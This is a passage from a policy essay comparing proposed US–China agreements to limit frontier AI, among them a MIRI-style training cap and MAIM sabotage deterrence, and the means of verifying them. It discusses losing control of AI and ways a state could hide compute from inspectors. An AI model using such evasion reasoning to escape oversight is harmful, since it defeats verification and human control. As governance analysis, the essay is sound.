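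Parity also makes it harder to be careful, which its advocates tend to overlook. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so two equally advanced laboratories would have the least time for safety while their governments were negotiating. If the narrow estimates of the gap are right, the United States and China are close to that situation now.

Japan in 1922 and China in 1996 both signed agreements while behind, so the claim that only parity works is the weaker of the two views. Each had reason to think the agreement left it safe enough, and Japan also received something it valued. The claim about the American lead is true only if the United States is willing to trade away part of that lead. An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods wouldn't require this, because neither changes who is ahead. A cap on training would, and the United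 States has so far offered China neither chips nor a ceiling under which it could catch up.

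## What agreements have been proposed, from shared testing to a halt?

Few published proposals include the trade that a cap on training would need. Some require so little of either side that no trade is necessary, and others rely on threats or on winning the race. The most demanding proposal would stop it, and its drafters admit that this gives up the American lead.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What it restricts | What each side gives up | What happens to a violator |
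|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing practice | United States and China | Nothing | Some technical knowledge | Nothing, since there are no obligations |
| Ban on one use of AI | At least the states able to use AI that way | For example, AI launching nuclear weapons | One military option | Blame, or the other side does the same |
| Halt before superintelligence | United States and China, then nearly everyone | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chips | The United States its lead, China its chance to overtake | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
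| Deterrence by sabotage | Nobody has to sign | Attempts to reach superintelligence alone | The safety of its own projects from attack | Rivals sabotage its project |
| Winning first | United States and its allies | China's access to chips | The United States nothing yet, China its hope of parity | Tighter export controls |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Nothing yet | Little so far | No announced penalty |

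### Comparing tests

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that government specialists from both countries meet regularly to compare how they test models. They would start with tests for three risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would also compare remedies, such as ways to keep a model inside a controlled environment. Neither country would make its safeguards conditional on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this "parallel" action.

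Sheehan's colleague Singer makes a similar case and thinks talks could go better now than in 2024, because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. Singer would still reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington relaxes export controls in return for Chinese safety measures.

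Others want somewhat more than an exchange. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials hoped before the September summit to set up a joint working group with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, but they had to fit AI into the trade talks instead. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for "shared standards and testing" and thought the deal would fit on one page, as Ma (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*. A shared standard is a bigger commitment than it sounds, because a model can fail it, and the deal would have to settle who judges the result and whether the company may release the model anyway.

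The main weakness of an exchange is that a laboratory could discover that its model is dangerous, tell the other side how it found out, and carry on anyway. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, would therefore aim for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the governments trust each other too little for this, but that red lines might come later if the exchange builds confidence.

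They are probably right about the timing. They do not stress that an exchange could also bring American and Chinese officials' estimates of the danger closer together, if both see similar test results. This matters because cooperation in the models of the race depends on a shared estimate.

Letting both sides test the same models would help, but it is unlikely. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to a group of organisations so that they could fix their software, and the group has grown to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the subject off the agenda because it is too sensitive in Washington.

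### Banning one use at a time

Bans on particular uses of AI have made more progress with leaders than any other proposal. Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear launch in 2024, and Bessent reported a vaguer understanding about military decisions in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the latter understanding will work.

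*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes, as an early step, that the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, financial systems and hospitals. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The two countries would give up more by making this promise than by agreeing not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, since few generals want a machine to do that, but armed forces do prepare cyberattacks in peacetime.

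Such bans do not slow the laboratories, and a violation may be discovered only when it does damage. Even then, the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove who was responsible. The best defence of these bans is that they address a different danger. A rule on nuclear launch would not stop a country from losing control of AI, but it could keep a false alarm from becoming a war. It can also work fairly well without trust, because a state that keeps humans in charge of its own missiles is no weaker if its rival cheats.

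### MIRI's draft for a halt

The idea of a treaty to stop dangerous AI development is a few years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty is much more detailed.

It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over the training code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

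Companies had already exceeded the draft's main limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times the limit. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Within 120 days, each country would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared and monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need almost two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner could not easily train a forbidden model on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

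That calculation holds only if algorithms stop improving. According to figures cited in the draft, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴. MIRI therefore wants to ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, while exempting safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades. One condition for ending it might be that safety researchers had been solving problems of control for years.

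A violator would first face closer monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The member taking action would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to send its large clusters abroad or disable them, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving.

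The draft would be hard to enforce against its two strongest members. Its Executive Council acts by consensus, and at first only the United States and China belong to it, so either could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. Baruch's plan of 1946 would have denied the great powers a veto over punishment, but MIRI's draft allows one, presumably because neither government would sign otherwise. The council could discipline a small country, but if the United States or China thought the other was cheating, its main remedy would be to act alone, and ultimately to attack the other's data centres.

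An attack on a nuclear power could start a war as terrible as the accident it was meant to prevent. MIRI replies that explicit rules make cheating less tempting and attacks less likely, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the risk. This is a reasonable answer for a leader who believes the chance is that high. MIRI concedes that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

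Critics could also object that governments would gain new powers to track researchers and control computing. MIRI accepts this danger, but thinks it is smaller than the danger of leaving superintelligence in the hands of the one to ten people who might control the company that built it.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their paper, claims that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a permanent advantage, and that knowing this should discourage states from starting such projects.

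The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation, but MAIM relies on pre-emptive action. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state would begin with mild interference and escalate if the rival continued. The clearest trigger would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. To prevent uncontrolled escalation, the governments would discuss their red lines, let each other see more of what their data centres do, and avoid fortifying those centres heavily.

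The threat of sabotage is a good deterrent only if a state would rather stop its AI project than have it sabotaged. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the result is much the same, since the state loses its project either way, so a determined government might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the government would still have to spend heavily on protecting the project, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their answer is only partly convincing, because an attempt that rivals fail to notice could win the race.

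So the system depends on how well rivals can see each other, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they see too little. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and attack. It might also focus on chips and miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Knowing that the other might strike by mistake, each government could be tempted to strike first.

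Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They also think recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. The first point is fair, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate self-defence makes it easier for a frightened government to act on bad intelligence. The trigger for sabotage is also unclear, because laboratories can hand research over to AI gradually, and there may be no clear point at which human researchers are no longer needed.

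*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that leaders would carry out the threat, because destroying a data centre would be drastic and states have mostly used such sabotage in wartime. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence will be temporary in any case, because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to stop.

MAIM and a treaty have more in common than they appear to. MIRI's draft treaty relies on the same threat as a last resort, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* traces the idea to a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that members of a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as scaffolding for enforceable agreements. The practical difference is that a laboratory would know what a treaty allows but would have to guess what its rival will tolerate under MAIM.

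Some researchers would rather make each country better able to survive the other's success. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, including that of the AI industry. Making the industry resilient conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres remain vulnerable.

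### Winning first

American policy comes closest to the view that the United States should secure its lead and settle the rules from that position. In May, Bessent said that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", and that he wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and spread them around the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls his position "leadership enables dialogue". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell advanced technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. On 2 October, a week after the Washington summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology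 companies.

McGuire is more moderate. He wants tighter export controls to keep the largest possible lead, but he would hold safety talks at the same time and exclude the controls from them.

The argument for this view is that a large lead leaves time for safety work and strengthens Washington's bargaining position. But neither Bessent nor Trump has publicly said how large a lead would be enough to stop and negotiate.

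A good moment to negotiate may never come. While the US lead is only a few months, China can wait to catch up. Katzke and Futerman warned that China may attack once the lead is about to become decisive, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a rival could treat an attempt to gain a decisive lead as an act of war. After a decisive victory, the United States would no longer need to offer China anything. If the winning AI system escaped control along the way, there would be nobody to bargain with.

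### China's organisation

Since 2023 China has supported an international AI institution within the United Nations framework. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements in favour of common rules. China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026 Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. MIRI wants a halt and reads these statements hopefully. They show that senior Chinese officials talk openly about losing control of AI, but none of the quoted passages includes a proposal to limit training.

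China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to found it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. The organisation will have its seat in Shanghai and operate independently, though it promises to uphold the UN Charter. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The published summaries do not mention inspections, limits or penalties.

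Without the United States, the Shanghai organisation cannot restrain most of the world's leading laboratories, and Washington has already rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. American officials may also suspect that the organisation is a way for China to gain influence over countries that need cheap AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the best answer to these objections in Shanghai, when he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Countries that had no part in writing a rule are less likely to enforce it. But that is a reason to include them in a deal between the United States and China, and the organisation has not yet produced one.

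Russia has joined China's project and has not promoted a prominent plan of its own for limiting advanced AI, which fits its limited influence over who builds the technology. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A bargain between the US and China would therefore have to reassure Russia that neither was still moving towards a lead it could not counter in these ways.

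### Do small agreements lead to large ones?

MIRI's draft comes with a possible route to a full agreement. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, send each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce very large training runs in advance. Limits would come next, followed by the full agreement.

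The two governments have already taken some of the early steps by making the promise on nuclear launch and setting up the incident channel. Yearly reports and advance notice are still missing, and these matter more for a later cap because each government would learn something about what the other is building. Comparing tests does not by itself lead to a cap. Specialists could do it for ten years without learning when the other side's next training run begins, and MacCarthy and Schonander want any wider forum that grows out of the specialists' exchange to remain "rigidly non-regulatory".

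The history of limits on nuclear testing gives some support to the gradual approach. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Washington and Moscow agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons in 1974, and a treaty banning all tests followed in 1996. But that treaty came 33 years after the first ban, and in the meantime the two countries exploded hundreds of bombs underground. Such slow progress would be of little use if superintelligence is only a few years away.

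Small agreements can also take the place of larger ones, since a leader who has signed something can tell worried voters that the problem is being dealt with. Trump refused further cooperation soon after the September summit, which shows at least that the incident channel did not commit him to a next step. A small deal is more likely to lead to further agreements if it sets a date for the next one and produces information needed for it.

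### Would two countries be enough?

The United States and China could begin a halt on their own, but they would need other countries to join to sustain it. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. According to Epoch AI, about 18% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to other countries.

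MIRI expects most governments to join if Washington and Beijing go first. Members would get security and access to AI for permitted uses, while outsiders would lose access to chips. Taiwan, the main source of AI chips, would be especially hard to include because Beijing does not accept it as a state. Nuclear energy offers a precedent, since Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

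Open-weight models are harder to bring into a deal, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of these were open. MIRI's draft would let people keep using them and prohibit only large modifications. Even that rule would be hard to enforce, because sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that may go unmonitored, could reach the limit of 10²³ operations for further training in about ten weeks.

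Open models already in circulation would not ruin a halt that began while they were still fairly harmless, since modest retraining is unlikely to turn one into a superintelligence. They do more damage to a deal on misuse. Two governments can persuade their companies to withhold a model that finds flaws in banking software, but the protection lasts only until someone releases an equally good open model, which on recent trends takes about four months. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest joint research on making open models harder to misuse, which they describe as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, each stronger open release also means a later halt would leave more capable AI in circulation.

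## Could each side check that the other had slowed down?

When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, quotes him as asking, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" In the earlier illustration, two equal states that both see a 10% danger should each slow down only if they are at least 53% confident that the other will too. Verification could supply some of that confidence. A limit on large training runs is easier to check than most rules about AI, because such runs need thousands of chips working for months.

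*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each side declares its large collections of AI chips and what it uses them for, and the other side checks the declarations. A government could cheat by lying about what a declared site is doing, by truthfully declaring a run that breaks the rules and hoping nobody notices, by leaving some of a declared site's work out of the declaration, or by keeping a whole site secret. A careful cheat will choose the method inspectors are worst at catching. If inspectors would catch nine in ten lies about declared sites but only four in ten secret sites, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 40%.

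### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors would start with the chips, because few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each AI chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reaches a declared data centre. Cameras and random spot checks would then show whether it stays there. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production.

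This would catch new chips that go missing, but it requires access that neither side will grant easily. Huawei's chips come from factories in China, so American inspectors would have to work there, and Chinese inspectors would want the same access in Taiwan.

Tracking new chips also does nothing about chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A million would be enough for at least ten such projects, though the missing chips probably have many different owners.

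Smuggled chips are especially hard to track because there may be no sales records to follow. To declare its chips honestly, Beijing would have to list those that Washington had forbidden it to buy, so it would probably want a promise that the list would not lead to new penalties. Barnett, who works at MIRI, also warns that governments expecting a limit may stockpile chips before it begins.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

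Satellites are good at finding very large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about ten megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs big cooling towers or water chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every facility above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooler found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The ten-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

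Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power when closed. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had demand anywhere near as steady as the cluster's, so a cluster on its own meter would stand out.

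The power company in British Columbia set a precedent when it compared readings from different points on its network to find illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. The company cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. Grid data would not settle every case, so inspectors would have to visit some buildings. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace-safety inspections the United States carries out each year.

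Parshall's results are more hopeful than those of Koopmanschap and Barten, who had expected a 100-kilowatt site to be undetectable among millions of ordinary customers. But the results depend on records that the host country's utilities hold. A government could use those records to police its own companies, though Washington would have less reason to believe meter readings that Beijing had collected and handed over.

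Small sites matter more now that developers increasingly don't have to train a large model in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training spread over several clusters from training by volunteers who contribute their own machines. Both make a project harder to find and shut down. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips rather than buildings. Barnett mentions another remedy, which is to limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, because the usual methods require each site to hold a full copy of the model.

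People may be the best source of information about a secret project. The published credits name 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models, and anyone on a team that large could reveal what it was doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection at any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

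It is uncertain how well this would work, because a government could use a small, loyal team and watch it closely. AI systems are also taking over much of the research, so fewer people know what a laboratory is doing.

### Checking what the declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Developers normally save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could pick a random stretch of the declared run, repeat the training from one saved copy with the declared code and data, and check whether the result roughly matches the next one. This tests whether the declaration is true, although researchers still need better ways to recognise forged records.

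Rerunning a declared job doesn't reveal jobs that the developer left out. To detect those, inspectors would estimate how much work all the chips at the site had done and subtract the declared work. Devices could sample the data passing between machines, or sensors could measure the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that records a cluster's traffic so that inspectors can later compare it with the declarations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200. Parshall cites related work in which researchers could tell training from ordinary use by the rhythm of a site's power consumption.

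Such estimates always have a margin of error, and a very low limit needs much more precise instruments than a high one. Suppose that inspectors can account for 97% of the work at a site with 10,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The unexplained 3% could add up to 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 39 days. Reaching 10²⁷, the limit in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would take more than a century.

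There is also a crude method that needs no new instruments. Inspectors could work at the site full-time, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and the operator would switch off any chips whose activity they could not establish. It is easy to confirm that chips are off, but switching them off also stops people from using existing models, so the owners would lose income and the agreement would lose supporters.

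### What is ready, and what it would cost

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if they took effect immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and include rapid progress in algorithms and easy distributed training. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an early agreement. They agree that most methods need years of research, but think physical access can often replace missing technology.

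| Method | How soon it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit and count chips | At once, if governments grant access (Scher and Thiergart) | Reveals little about what the chips are computing |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on how loyal people are and how well they lie |
| Devices attached outside the chips | From several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) to just under two years for designing and testing one type (Scher and Thiergart) | Some imprecision, and perhaps millions of devices to install |
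| New controls built into chips | Several years (Harack and colleagues) | Hard to secure, and hard for the other side to trust |

Attaching devices to existing chips is likely to be cheaper than building controls into new ones. If the security features in today's chips proved too weak, though, owners might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors would be simpler, but the most precise version needs one sensor for every chip. Inspectors could use one per rack of servers if they accepted a larger margin of error.

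Spending on the research has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading type of device, and a funder announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review from April, still concluded that chips that meter their own use and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model were not good enough to enforce an agreement. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap next year, they would have to begin with inspectors in each other's data centres and replace some of them with devices later.

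### A fixed limit catches less every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to between a third and a sixtieth of the previous year's level. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Epoch's figure measures money rather than training operations, but it is a convenient middle case.

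Suppose that the parties ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the limit in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, and that the weakest model they fear takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The table gives the operations needed to train an equally able model later, and the number of H100s that could perform them in 100 days at full speed. (Real projects run well below full speed, so they would need two or three times as many.)

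| Time | Needs fall 3-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ operations, 11,600 chips | the same | the same |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵, 3,900 chips | 7.7 × 10²⁴, 890 chips | 1.7 × 10²⁴, 190 chips |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵, 1,300 chips | 5.9 × 10²³, 68 chips | 2.8 × 10²², 3 chips |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴, 430 chips | 4.6 × 10²², 5 chips | 4.6 × 10²⁰, less than one chip |

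The feared model becomes legal after about 25 months at the slowest rate, 11 months at the middle rate and seven months at the fastest. It also becomes harder to find, because the site it needs shrinks. At the start, that site is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. After two years, even at the slowest rate, it looks like any other commercial building from above.

The parties could keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting regulators do this quickly whenever a model reaches a set test score with less computing than before. But each cut brings smaller sites and more owners under inspection, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do. A limit on training also misses abilities that a model gains when it runs longer on each question, which *Beyond Training* (2026) counts as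 a separate loophole.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so an agreement that limits chips may also slow the development of better algorithms. But about half of the innovations the paper traced behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

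That is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training. Scher lists 28 ways to check such a restriction, from automatic review of a laboratory's code to inspectors working in its offices. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Enforcing the restriction would still be harder than counting chips, and many scientists would object to it on principle. Without it, a cap on training would probably last a year or two before the parties had to tighten it, or less if efficiency improves at the faster rates.

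### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A government could not check a cap by testing the models that its rival's companies sell. Baker and colleagues note that such tests would miss a model that a laboratory used only for its own research or that a state used for cyberattacks. Monitoring chips avoids this problem, because training a secret model takes as much computing as training a public one.

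Models trained before the agreement would be harder to check. Laboratories may have strong models besides Claude Mythos that they have never released. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive, so a developer can delete one copy in front of inspectors but cannot prove that no others exist. Barnett adds that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor even very small clusters to stop anyone from using it.

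This gives cautious governments a reason to agree early. If both sides wait until someone has built a model they consider too dangerous, they will be trying to control a file instead of a data center.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A full declaration would include a model's weights, data and code, which a rival would most like to steal. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Past arms control had similar difficulties. For example, disputes over on-site inspections were one of the main obstacles to a complete ban on nuclear tests.

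Fear of spying applies to the equipment as much as to the inspectors. A sensor in a data centre could contain a hidden transmitter. A chip with built-in controls could let a foreign government track it or turn it off, and some proposals would openly do something similar, making chips stop working unless they receive regular permission. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that there were any, but it would have trouble proving this because, as Harack and colleagues explain, nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, at least not without destroying it.

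Devices outside the chip are easier to trust. Both countries could use the same simple, published design, make the parts in older factories that each side can watch, and take apart a random sample. They could also limit how much information a device can send, so that it could report a violation but not transmit a model.

Harack and colleagues suggest a way for inspectors to test secret data without seeing them. While a laboratory works, its equipment produces short codes that can later be used to confirm what the data were, but that don't reveal them. The laboratory then brings the data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes and check whether the training broke the rules, and only the result leaves the building. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which one side runs the machines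 while the other controls everything that enters or leaves the room.

Nobody has built such a centre for two rival powers. The nearest thing is a small trial in which Britain's AI Security Institute used security features in existing chips to run confidential tests with Anthropic. Those features are not yet strong enough to withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that it and its competitor AMD use for this purpose.

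The parties also have to decide who does the checking. Baker and colleagues think a third party would have less reason than a rival government to steal secrets, but would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has often learned of violations from national governments.

Military data centres are probably the hardest to inspect. Neither the Pentagon nor the Chinese armed forces will readily admit a rival's inspectors, and exempting military sites would leave room for the kind of project the other side fears. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment now, so that later inspections would reveal less about that equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up comparable secrets when they told each other where their nuclear bases were and let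 in foreign inspectors under constant escort.

### Promises about military use

Trump and Xi have gone further in discussing military uses of AI than limits on training, but limits on training would be much easier to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today. They expect that five years of serious effort would improve this only to "limited" but would make rules on data centres verifiable.

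A large training run would be easier to inspect than the software that guides a drone. The training run needs thousands of chips, megawatts of power and months of work in one or more buildings. The drone's software runs on a small computer inside the drone, which may be anywhere. To learn whether the drone waits for a person's approval before attacking, an inspector would have to read some of an army's most secret code, and the army could install a different version the next day.

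In November 2026, Scott Bessent described an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions. This would be even harder to verify, because it concerns what happens inside a headquarters during a crisis, where neither side could watch the other's officers. Afterwards, each side probably could not tell whether the other's commander had weighed a machine's recommendation or simply accepted it. The 2024 promise on nuclear launch has the same problem.

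A promise not to attack power grids or hospitals with AI would be hard to check even before an attack, because states can develop and stockpile cyberweapons in secret.

Inspectors have done better when a treaty limited something they could count. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, Americans and Soviets watched each other destroy missiles. Limits on AI can be harder to inspect, because a drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look identical to one that does not.

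## When has scientific advice led leaders to accept limits, and when has it not?

A president cannot personally judge whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre, just as Dwight Eisenhower could not read a seismogram. Cold War leaders who considered limiting a new weapon depended on scientists to tell them how dangerous it was and whether a rival could cheat. Scientists gave such advice about the hydrogen bomb, nuclear testing, germ weapons and missile defence, and each time other scientists pressed for the weapon.

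### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

Harry Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss proposed that the United States respond by developing a hydrogen bomb. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American weapons programme. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez also lobbied for it. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses that explosion to fuse light ones, and its builders can make it as powerful as they like by adding more fuel.

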